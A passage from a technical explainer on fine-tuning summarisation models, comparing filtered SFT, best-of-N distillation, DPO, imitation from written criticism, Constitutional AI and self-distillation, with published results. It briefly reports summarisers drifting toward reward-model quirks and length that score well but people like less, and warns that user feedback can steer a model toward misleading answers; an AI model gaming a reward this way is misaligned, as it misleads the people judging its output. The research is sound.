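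Repeating the process improves the model further, and a reward model makes the repetition practical. In RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023), the current model generates several outputs for each prompt, SFT trains it on the highest-scoring one, and the updated model generates the next batch. ReST (reinforced self-training, 2023) fine-tunes on each batch several times, raising the score threshold each time, before drawing new samples.

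In their basic form, these methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Agent Q* (2024), a study of AI agents, notes that only the limited number of training rounds limits this drift. It also reports that filtering followed by SFT tends to do worse than reinforcement learning on text generation, particularly on reasoning tasks. In summarisation, repeated rounds can also select for the same quirks of the reward model each time, so the summariser can end up producing summaries that score highly but that people like less.

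### Reproducing the best of N in a single sample

Best-of-N selection gives good results without any training, but it requires generating N summaries for every request. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, calls this impractical even for moderate N. Training a model to imitate the selected summaries moves the extra computation to training, after which a single sample should be about as good as the best of N.

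It is possible to write down the distribution that such a model has to learn. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the starting model's summaries that score below *y*. For *y* to win, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, and any of the N samples could be the winner, so

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

With N = 8, a summary of median quality becomes one sixteenth as likely as before, and the very best summaries become almost eight times as likely. Because *F*(*y*) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the model's own samples, the KL divergence from the starting model is a simple integral:

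$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

In natural logarithms, this is 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64, so the extra distance of two requires eight times as many samples.

The formula is exact if the N samples are independent draws from the starting model, a fixed scorer ranks them without ties, and each possible summary has negligible probability. Otherwise the true distance is smaller. For the half-good model in the earlier example, a scorer that only distinguishes good summaries from bad ones and breaks ties at random gives a distance of 0.13 for N = 2, whereas the formula gives 0.19. For a model that always writes the same summary, the distance is zero for every N. The formula describes the selected summaries, so it applies to a model trained on them only if that model reproduces their distribution exactly.

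Plain SFT on the winners is the simplest way to learn this distribution. Google DeepMind researchers proposed BOND (best-of-N distillation) in 2024. It explicitly trains the model to match the distribution, and it estimates how each output ranks among the model's own samples.

Repeated rounds of imitation can match a large N with fewer samples. If a model learns the best-of-8 distribution exactly, the best of eight samples from the new model has the same distribution as the best of 64 from the original. Two rounds therefore need 16 samples per document instead of 64. In practice, each round adds its own imitation errors.

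### When filtering follows the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters θ to increase the expected reward. Let *R* be 1 for a summary that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The direction of steepest increase, called the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

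Rejected summaries contribute zero to the right-hand side, so it equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over accepted summaries. That average is the direction of an SFT step on those summaries. For a single document, SFT on accepted samples from the current model therefore moves in the same direction as the policy gradient and differs only in step size.

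Across many documents, the two still agree if training pools every accepted sample, because documents with a high acceptance rate contribute more samples. If training keeps exactly one winner per document, hard and easy documents count equally and the two no longer agree.

The equivalence strictly holds only for the first step, after which the stored samples come from a slightly older model. Let μ be the distribution that produced them. The expected reward of the current model is still an average over μ, provided each sample has a weight of π/μ. Any positive number *u* is at least 1 + log *u*, so

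$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R \log \pi(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

SFT on the accepted samples maximises the average on the right. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses this kind of lower bound to explain why filtering followed by SFT often works well. Training raises the lower bound on the expected reward, but the gap between the two widens as the model moves away from the source of its samples. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also makes this point.

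To narrow the gap, Qin and Springenberg weight each accepted sample by how much more likely it has become since it was generated. They report a score of 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found a smaller benefit: the weighting averaged 31.86 on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 30.28 for plain SFT. In some of its other tests, the weighting did worse than plain SFT. Answers to mathematics problems are easier to check than summaries, so these results may not carry over to summarisation.

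The two objectives also lead to different end points. Any model that writes only acceptable summaries earns the maximum reward, whatever mix of them it writes. SFT instead leads to the mix that μ would produce with its rejected summaries removed. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, training without negative examples keeps the model close to the source of its data and limits its progress until it generates new samples. If the source is a different model, SFT also teaches that model's habits. It can even make a strong summariser worse, since the better of two weak summaries may still be worse than what the strong model would have written.

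Ordinary references are the extreme case because a person wrote them. *GFT* (2026) shows that SFT on a single fixed target is equivalent to a policy gradient that rewards only an exact copy of that target and weights the reward by the inverse of the model's probability of writing it. A reference that the model would write once in a million attempts therefore gets a weight of a million. Training on the model's own filtered samples does not give unlikely texts this extra weight.

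### What the rejected summary adds

As long as the samples come from the current model, leaving out the rejected summaries doesn't change the expected direction of training. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples is zero, so subtracting a constant (a baseline) from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. With an acceptance rate of 70% as the baseline, accepted summaries count +0.3 instead of 1 and rejected ones −0.7 instead of 0, which usually reduces random variation between batches.

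*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT in effect uses a baseline of zero, and so treats every target as equally informative. It gives a target the same weight whether acceptable samples for that document are rare or almost every sample is acceptable.

Rejected summaries matter more when training has to extract as much as possible from one batch of labels. In the earlier example, labellers prefer a good summary to a bad one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The best policy under DPO's loss multiplies the odds of a good summary by $e^{0.99/\beta}$. β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the odds rise from 1:1 to about 21,000:1. SFT on the chosen summaries raises them only to 1.6:1. Further rounds of SFT can raise the odds more, but each round needs new samples and new judgements.

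The same amplification applies to preferences that people would not endorse on reflection. Suppose half the summaries are long, and in pairs with one long and one short summary, labellers prefer the long one 55% of the time because it looks thorough. After SFT on the chosen summaries, 52.5% are long. At DPO's optimum with β = 0.1, 88% are long. Discarding the rejected summaries gives up much of the possible improvement, but it also limits the harm from a slight bias in the labels.

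In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this amplification with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers contained 5.9 sections with bold headings on average. They used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three such sections to answers with two. The model learned to add sections, and its average rose to 81.1, far beyond the three in the preferred answers, with almost every word turned into a heading. SFT on the three-section answers instead lowered the original model's average to 4.4, closer to the examples.

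Those DPO odds are theoretical optima, and training usually falls well short of them. On two chat datasets, Zhang and Ranganath found that SFT on preferred answers performed about as well as their theory predicts, but RLHF fell well below its predicted win rate. They therefore rank RLHF first and SFT last by what each method could achieve, and reverse that order for ease of optimisation.

Negative examples can also make training unstable. The log-probability of a rejected text has no lower limit, so an objective that simply pushes it down can keep improving forever while the model gets much worse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives this as a reason for removing negative examples, since the objective then has an upper limit.

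### Evidence from summarisation

The TL;DR experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* compared three ways of using the preference data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. All three started from the same version of GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters that had already been trained on summaries written by Reddit users. The first applied SFT to the preferred summaries, the second applied DPO to the pairs, and the third used RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged the results against the reference summaries. At temperature zero, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model.

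The preference data came from a different but similarly trained SFT model, so the preferred summaries were probably only a little better than GPT-J's own. The worked example suggests that imitating such summaries once would produce a barely visible gain. The null result fits that prediction, so it provides little evidence about what repeated rounds could achieve.

GPT-4 may also have exaggerated the gap. In a separate check, people preferred the starting model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, whereas GPT-4 preferred them only 32% of the time. That check did not include the model trained on preferred summaries, which GPT-4 may also have underrated.

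*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO using a more recent model and a wider range of documents. Its dataset, FeedSum, draws on 14,000 documents from seven sources, including news, government reports, medical papers and meetings. Thirteen language models summarised the documents, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model graded the summaries on three qualities.

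- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are true to the document.
- Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers.
- Conciseness is the share of its sentences that convey a key fact.

The team then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in several ways. One version imitated the human references, and another imitated the highest-graded of the 13 summaries of each document. The DPO version learned from 92,000 pairs in which the chosen summary had an average grade of at least 80% and the rejected one was at least 20 points lower. An automated evaluation on 1,400 new documents also measured abstractiveness, which is how much a summary uses its own wording instead of copying.

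| Training of Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
| SFT on human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| SFT on the best of 13 summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| DPO on chosen and rejected summaries | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.691 |

SFT on the best summaries raised the model's average over all four measures only from 0.648 to 0.651, while DPO reached 0.723. But the best summaries were chosen using grades on only the first three measures. SFT raised the average on those from 0.632 to 0.672, so the model did learn some of the qualities for which the summaries were chosen. It also began to copy more from the documents. Song and colleagues attribute this to SFT using a single target summary per document, whereas DPO's pairs include several acceptable ones.

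DPO also had more data, with 92,000 pairs compared with at most one target for each of 14,000 documents. That probably doesn't explain its lead, because DPO trained on just 13,000 pairs averaged 0.707 on the three graded qualities. But each pair contains two summaries, so this comparison isn't perfectly matched either.

Another concern is that the evaluation used much the same kind of automated grading as the training data. The overall trends held when GPT-4o graded the summaries. Human judges confirmed that DPO improved on the untrained model but did not rate the SFT versions. Using rejected summaries did not guarantee an improvement, since PPO with a reward model trained on the same feedback averaged 0.619, below the untrained model.

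### How good the chosen text is compared with the model

Results from general chat models help explain when the rejected text matters. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank several answers to each prompt by quality, then varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from low to best quality raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 on UltraFeedback, the larger of their two datasets. When the chosen answer was always the best one, changing the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

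When the chosen answers are better, the gap between them and the rejected answers is usually wider too, so the team separated the two effects. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4.

They also compared SFT on the best answers with a form of DPO that treated those answers as chosen and the model's own current outputs as rejected. On UltraFeedback, SFT raised the score from 12.7 to 35.8, and DPO raised it to 37.6. Pan and colleagues prove that when β is small, this form of DPO is nearly the same as SFT with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because of the zero average described earlier, the effects of rejected texts drawn from the current model mostly cancel out, so the chosen texts determine the direction of training.

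Geng and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which even the chosen answers were weak. They kept only the UltraFeedback answers that came from models clearly weaker than the Llama 3 models they were training. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. In another test, the chosen answers were the model's own and the rejected ones came from a smaller Llama model. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2, so the gain came from preferring the better answer, not from DPO training in general.

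The same approach worked on a larger scale. DPO raised the score of Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, from 57.2 to 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, using pairs that treated a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o's judgements, produced 63.0. But DPO made the 8-billion-parameter model worse when the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models with 14 or 32 billion. The team suspects that the model learned to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

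The two studies disagree about how much the quality of the chosen text matters to DPO. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit from improving the chosen answers once they matched the model being trained, whereas Pan and colleagues found that quality mattered most. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found large effects on a chat test, but their scores for knowledge and mathematics varied much less.

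The two studies' SFT results are compatible, because imitation helped when the targets were better than the model's own output and hurt when they were worse. The summarisation results fit this pattern. FeedSum's best summaries were chosen from the outputs of 13 models, several of them much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model that imitated them, and SFT improved that model's average score on the qualities used to choose them. The preferred TL;DR summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, and imitating them made no significant difference.

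## Imitating summaries rewritten after written criticism

A labeller can add a missing detail by writing a criticism of a summary, but not by picking the better of two summaries that both omit it. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) uses such criticisms to produce training targets.

### From a criticism to a training target

In their 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues applied the method to 5,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

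1. A model drafts a summary of the post.
2. A person writes a short criticism of the draft's most important shortcoming.
3. A model receives the post, the draft and the criticism, and writes five refinements.
4. A model trained to follow instructions answers yes or no to whether a refinement improves on the draft by taking up the criticism. The team worded this question in five ways and kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".
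5. SFT trains the summariser to produce that refinement from the post alone, so the finished model needs no criticism when people use it.

In principle, the cycle then repeats with drafts from the newly trained model, but in the main experiment the team ran it only once. FeedME, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, wrote the drafts and refinements and also did the judging. Customers could not fine-tune FeedME, so the team instead trained the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the results.

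The criticisms came from 31 experienced annotators and averaged 20 tokens. About 77% concerned missing content, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. Annotators took 183 seconds on average to write a criticism, only about 7% less than the 196 seconds they took to write an ideal summary. Choosing between two summaries took 62 seconds. The annotators wrote the ideal summary last, when they already knew the post well, so they would probably have needed longer if they had written it first.

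### The derivation and its shortcuts

The theory behind ILF begins with an ideal distribution in which better summaries are exponentially more likely:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\beta R(x, y)}$$

Here *R* is a score for quality, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. Bringing the model π close to this ideal means minimising the KL divergence from $p^*$ to π, which, as with ordinary references, amounts to minimising the average of −log π(*y* | *x*) over summaries drawn from $p^*$. But nobody can draw summaries from $p^*$ or add up the terms for every possible summary. Importance sampling avoids the problem by drawing from another distribution *q*, the proposal, and correcting for the difference with a weight:

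$$-\sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

In ILF the proposal is the whole chain of drafting, criticising and rewriting. With $y_0$ for the draft and *f* for the criticism,

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi_{\text{rewrite}}(y \mid x, y_0, f)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; \pi_{\text{draft}}(y_0 \mid x)$$

The criticism serves to move *q* towards good summaries, so that a handful of samples is likely to contain one.

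Each sampled refinement should now get the weight $p^*/q$. Computing *q* would require the probability of every criticism that a person might write, so the team assumes that *q* is the same for all the refinements of a post. It then cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

Suppose three refinements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 1 their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, and with β = 10 they are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The team lets β go to infinity, which gives the top refinement $\hat y$ a weight of one and the others zero. The loss is then −log π($\hat y$ | *x*), which is plain SFT on one refinement.

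β has the opposite effect here to the β in RLHF's KL penalty. There the best policy contains the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small β means a strong pull towards high rewards, whereas in this derivation a large β does. (An appendix to the 2023 paper derives ILF a second time, as Bayesian inference, and there β divides the reward.)

Each shortcut has a drawback. Correct weights would count a refinement for less if the rewriting model was more likely to produce it. Treating *q* as constant removes that correction, so the weighted refinements follow a distribution proportional to $q\,e^{\beta R}$ instead of $e^{\beta R}$. If FeedME overuses some stock opening, the targets will overuse it too. An infinite β also fits poorly with the stated aim of learning a diverse set of good summaries, because the ideal distribution then puts all its probability on the top-scoring summary. Any remaining diversity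 comes from chance differences in the five refinements the model wrote.

The judge's score also replaces *R*, but it measures how well a refinement takes up the criticism, not how good the refinement is overall. For example, if the criticism of a beach-post summary is that it omits the first date, a refinement that adds the date but changes the bicycle ride to a train journey could still score highly.

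### Whether a model can act on a criticism

ILF works only if the rewriting model follows written feedback, so a separate experiment tested this. Each model received program-generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, with instructions to remove up to three specific ones and change nothing else. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 8.2%, and the two smaller ones scored under 2%. Instruction training did not help, as the largest FeedME model scored 35.8%.

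Exact match is a strict test because a single stray change counts as failure. Still, the largest models tested failed at a simple edit more than half the time, and the researchers used only the 175-billion-parameter models from then on.

### A hundred criticisms, then five thousand

The first test on summaries, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), used only 100 draft summaries, which the researchers criticised themselves. FeedME (which the 2022 paper calls InstructGPT) generated 20 refinements of each draft. The researchers kept the refinement closest in meaning to the criticism, as measured by a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen refinements and compared its summaries of 100 new Reddit posts with those the posters had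 written.

Evaluators preferred the ILF model's summaries 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time, compared with 44.0 ± 5.0% after SFT on FeedME's unrefined drafts, 35.0 ± 4.8% for FeedME itself and 19.0 ± 3.9% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. The abstract describes this as roughly human-level summarisation from 100 pieces of feedback. But 25 of the 32 points gained over GPT-3 without fine-tuning came from imitating FeedME's drafts, which required no criticism. The evaluators were also the researchers who had written the criticisms.

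The 2023 study repeated the experiment with 50 times as many criticisms, independent judges and 698 test posts. It measured how often judges preferred each model's summaries to the annotators' summaries. Those are much better than the Reddit authors' own, so win rates from the two studies are not comparable. After training on 5,000 examples, the ILF model won 31.3 ± 1.7% of the time, compared with 28.9 ± 1.7% for SFT on the annotators' own summaries, 27.3 ± 1.7% for SFT on the drafts and 22.5 ± 1.6% for FeedME without further training.

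Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms fine-tuning on human summaries, but it is safer to read their results as a tie. ILF leads by 2.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is also 2.4 if the two estimates are independent. They are probably not quite independent, since judges ranked both models' summaries of the same posts together, and a direct comparison would have been more informative. ILF did lead at all three training sizes (100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples). In a second evaluation with a different comparison set, however, its win rate was 36.0 ± 1.8%, against 35.4 ± 1.8% for fine-tuning on human summaries.

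The strong result with 100 examples did not recur. ILF and SFT on drafts both scored 19.6 ± 1.5%, below FeedME. The 2022 criticisms came from a few researchers who were told to say how the summary should improve, while the crowd's comments were freer and more varied. Choosing by similarity of meaning, which had worked earlier, did no better than a random pick in the new data (48.3 ± 3.0%). The two studies differ in so many other ways, from prompts to evaluators, that it is hard to identify a single cause.

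The model's summaries won about half the time against the annotators' summaries only when a reward model selected them. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on 5,000 comparisons by the same annotators and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each test post. With ILF, the win rate was 50.8 ± 1.9% in the second evaluation. The same selection from FeedME's summaries, without ILF, gave 45.1 ± 1.9%. ILF therefore added about six points, roughly twice the standard error of the difference, which supports the claim that criticisms and comparisons carry different information. But the selection added about 15 points to the ILF model's 36.0%, and the comparisons took about 85 hours to collect, against some 250 hours for the criticisms.

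Small experiments with repeated rounds gave mixed results. Each round used 100 new refinements, and in the second and third rounds people criticised drafts from the newly trained model. After three rounds, the model won 50.9 ± 1.9% of comparisons with one trained from scratch on 300 first-round refinements. A model trained from scratch on the pooled refinements from all three rounds did better, winning 55.6 ± 1.9%. The researchers suspect that training on one batch after another makes the model forget what it learned from earlier batches. But pooling refinements from only two rounds showed no benefit (48.9 ± 1.9%), which they could not explain.

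They also trained a model to criticise a draft before rewriting it, and it won only 26.1 ± 1.7% of the time.

### What the criticism adds

The 2023 study compared refinements with the original drafts to separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of rewriting. A second group of crowd workers checked whether each refinement incorporated the main point of the criticism.

| Summary | Wins over the draft | Takes up the main point |
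|---|---|---|
| Refinement without criticism | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with criticism, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with criticism, picked by the judge | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Annotator's own summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Half of the refinements' advantage over the draft came from asking the model to improve it without giving any criticism. Adding the criticism contributed 4.5 points and selecting among the refinements 5.2, each less than two standard errors. The criticism had a much clearer effect on content, raising the share of refinements that fixed the main problem by almost 19 points. But half of the randomly picked refinements still failed to fix it, even with the criticism in the prompt.

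In the 2022 study, asking for a rewrite without giving any criticism brought no improvement (50.3 ± 2.6%), while the researchers' own criticisms raised the figure to 60.5 ± 3.0%. Criticism that explains how to fix a problem may be more useful to a model than criticism that only identifies it.

The paper presents the annotators' 74.0% as something they achieved without access to the feedback. But the same person wrote both the criticism and the ideal summary of each post, so the summary would be unlikely to often repeat a fault its writer had just pointed out.

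Length may also explain some of the improvement. On the 200 posts used for development, the team tested several ways of choosing among the five refinements and measured how often people preferred the choice to a random one. The judge model's choice won 56.0 ± 3.0% of the time, while the longest refinement won 65.0 ± 2.7%. Two reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons did no better than the length rule, at 63.3% and 61.8%. Most criticisms concerned missing content, so longer refinements may really have been better, but the evaluators may also have favoured length itself. FeedME's drafts averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' summaries 41, and the reported win rates are not adjusted for this difference. ILF may therefore partly teach the model to use more of the 48-token limit, which it could learn without criticism.

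### Why weaker targets can teach as much

The annotators' summaries were clearly better than the refinements, but training on them worked no better. The 2023 study offers an explanation based on how predictable each kind of target was. The table gives GPT-3's average loss on 1,000 targets of each kind before fine-tuning. It also gives the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from GPT-3, measured on text the fine-tuned model generates.

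| Training target | Target's wins over the draft | GPT-3's loss on the target | Trained model's wins over human summaries | KL divergence from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 50% (by definition) | 1.19 | 27.3% | 0.83 |
| Refinements | 69.1% | 1.37 | 31.3% | 1.10 |
| Human summaries | 83.2% | 1.61 | 28.9% | 0.55 |

The refinements were easier for GPT-3 to predict than the human summaries, presumably because a closely related model had written them. After training on refinements, it also had a much lower loss on new refinements than a model trained on human summaries had on new human summaries. It therefore matched its targets more closely, which could make up for the refinements' lower quality. But predictability cannot be enough by itself, because the drafts were the easiest targets to predict and produced the weakest of the three models. On this account, a good target improves on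 what the model would write without being too hard for it to predict.

Scheurer and colleagues expected training on refinements to change the model less than training on human summaries, because refinements should be closer to what the model already writes. Instead, ILF moved the model furthest from GPT-3, as measured by KL divergence in both directions. (Their text ranks human summaries second, but their figures rank them last.) They suggest that this larger change may partly explain ILF's larger gains. Perhaps refinements by one model share a style and so change the parameters in a consistent direction, while summaries by 31 people change them in different directions.

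The measurement is indirect because the team sampled 64-token texts with no post in the prompt, so the figures describe changes in the model's general writing, not its summaries. They matter because earlier research had linked a greater distance from the starting model to undesirable behaviour in models trained on comparisons, though it is unknown whether the link holds for ILF.

### Repairing programs

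ILF can be tested more cleanly on programs than on summaries, because running a program shows whether a refinement works. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used 974 beginner's exercises in Python and CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. For exercises on which all 30 attempts had failed, annotators explained what was wrong with one attempt and repaired it with as few changes as possible. This took 27 minutes and cost $23 per program on average.

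When prompted with one example, a model of this size could hardly use such explanations and repaired only 2% of programs per attempt. After fine-tuning on 44 human repairs, it repaired 19%. The word-removal test had only prompted small models, so it did not show what they could learn. The fine-tuned model then made 30 attempts at each of 128 further exercises and repaired 78 of them (61%) at least once. The team trained a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono on one working repair for each of those 78.

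On 100 test exercises, the resulting model succeeded in 36% of single attempts, up from 26% before training. Training on human-written repairs of the same exercises gave 33%, and training on the benchmark's own model solutions gave 22%. The lead over human repairs is small for 100 exercises. The gap between 33% and 22% is more informative, because people wrote both sets of programs and all of them worked. The human repairs stayed close to what the model had written, while more of the official solutions had very low probability under the model. The pattern matches the one in summarisation, and here the targets that were harder to imitate were just as correct as the easier ones.

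Chen and colleagues also checked that the model was using the explanations. When they paired each program with an explanation written for a different one, the share of exercises repaired within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. Repairs succeeded less often when an explanation covered several bugs than when it covered one.

When InstructGPT wrote the explanations and repairs, the resulting models succeeded only 19% to 25% of the time, no better than the untrained model. The paper attributes this to the quality of the feedback, and a sample of 50 InstructGPT comments did include irrelevant remarks and praise for broken code. But the experiment changed who wrote the repairs as well as who wrote the feedback, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

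### Criticism from the model itself

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic removed the human critic almost entirely. They began with a chat model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its own answer using a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and revised the answer to address the criticism. It did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. This phase ended with SFT on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. People contributed the principles and a few worked examples.

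Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than the one that wrote the answers, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human judgements of harm. It was less helpful than either. A second phase, reinforcement learning on model-generated preferences, made it less harmful than both. Imitating revisions was therefore a starting point for reinforcement learning here, much as SFT on summaries is in RLHF.

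Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. According to a model trained on human judgements, critiques made the revisions of smaller models less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were usually still an improvement. The principles already describe the fault to look for, so a capable model may need no further comment. But a criticism of a particular summary can point out something the rewriting model would have missed and, judging by the uptake figures above, it often does.

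### Learning from the draft instead of a rewrite

More recent methods use the criticism without training on a rewritten text. They rely on the same ability as ILF, that a model answers better once it has read a comment, but they use its probabilities instead of its refinements. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply this to the follow-up messages that users send in ordinary conversations. After an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the user replies with a message *o*. The same model then computes the probability of each token of its original answer twice, with and without *o* in its prompt:

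$$A_k = \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, o, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})}{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})}$$

Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. Suppose a draft of the beach summary begins "Going on a date", and the user replies that it is his first date. With the reply in its prompt, the model might lower the probability of "a" from 0.6 to 0.2, since "my first" now fits better. The token's value is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. Tokens that the reply doesn't affect get values near zero. This approach is called self-distillation because the model with the reply in its prompt acts as teacher to the same model without it.

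Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast self-distillation with methods such as ILF, which train on texts that the better-informed model generates. In ILF, SFT raises the probability of every token in the refinement, whether or not it relates to the criticism. Self-distillation works on the model's own answer and can leave most of it unchanged. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found evidence that this difference matters for reasoning problems. Using a teacher given a step-by-step critique of the model's attempt led to a score 5.27 points higher than using a teacher given a correct solution. The critique changed probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed, whereas the solution changed them even at correct steps, because another derivation inevitably uses different words. An ideal summary written from scratch would presumably have the same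 drawback.

Self-distillation may work less well for omissions, which made up most of the criticisms of TL;DR summaries. If a draft leaves out the first date, it has no tokens mentioning it to reward. Penalising the words that took its place makes the right ones more likely, but a refinement shows the model directly how to include the missing fact.

To test their method on real users, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 logged conversations in which people had reacted to a chatbot's answers. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it gained about one to two and a half points on four other measures. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. To check that the gains did not come from copying the logged answers, they also tried SFT on those answers, which cut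 its score to 18.9. Many of the answers were by an older model and had displeased the user. Nobody rewrote them before training, so this result does not show how ILF would have done.

The same paper includes a test on TL;DR posts. A second model played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and replied to each summary accordingly. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's taste switched to its opposite, the trained model soon adapted. The preferences concerned style, and the model that played the user also judged the results, so the win rates show how quickly a summariser adapts but not whether its summaries became more accurate or complete. The researchers warn that the method does not distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt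 to steer the model towards misleading or unsafe answers.

Other recent work uses written comments to train a reward model instead of the model that writes the text. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the reward model learned as much from an expert grader's comments alone as from the comments together with the grader's scores and deliberations. A critic who can explain what is wrong with a summary may therefore not need to score it too.

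## Learning from summaries that people edited

A summary that a person has edited can be used directly as a training target. If the person only writes a criticism, a model must revise the summary, and it may fail to address the criticism or introduce a new error. An edited summary also stays close to what the model would have written if the editor changes only what needs changing. In the experiments on refinements and program repairs, such targets worked at least as well as texts that people wrote from scratch.

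Comparing the draft with the edited version also shows where the draft went wrong. A summary written from scratch shows this much less clearly, because many of its differences from the draft are only differences in wording. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) compared the two on clinical notes that a model had drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. Users' edits changed 6.17% of the tokens, whereas summaries that people had written independently differed from the model's drafts in 45.59%.

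### One corrected word under three losses

Suppose a model drafts "First date, driving to the beach" for the post about the bicycle trip, and an editor changes "driving" to "cycling". After "First date", the model gave "driving" a probability of 0.6, "cycling" 0.2 and all other words together 0.2.

The simplest approach is SFT on the edited text, which ignores the draft. Training raises the probability of every word in "First date, cycling to the beach", with the largest updates coming from words the model gave low probability, such as "cycling". The probability of the draft's "driving" falls only as a side effect.

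Yao and colleagues' method, sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), also uses the draft. An alignment algorithm lines up the two texts and marks each token of the draft as kept or removed. Let *y* be the draft, *y′* the edited text, *K* the positions of the kept tokens in the draft and *D* those of the removed ones. With equal weights for all groups of tokens, the loss is

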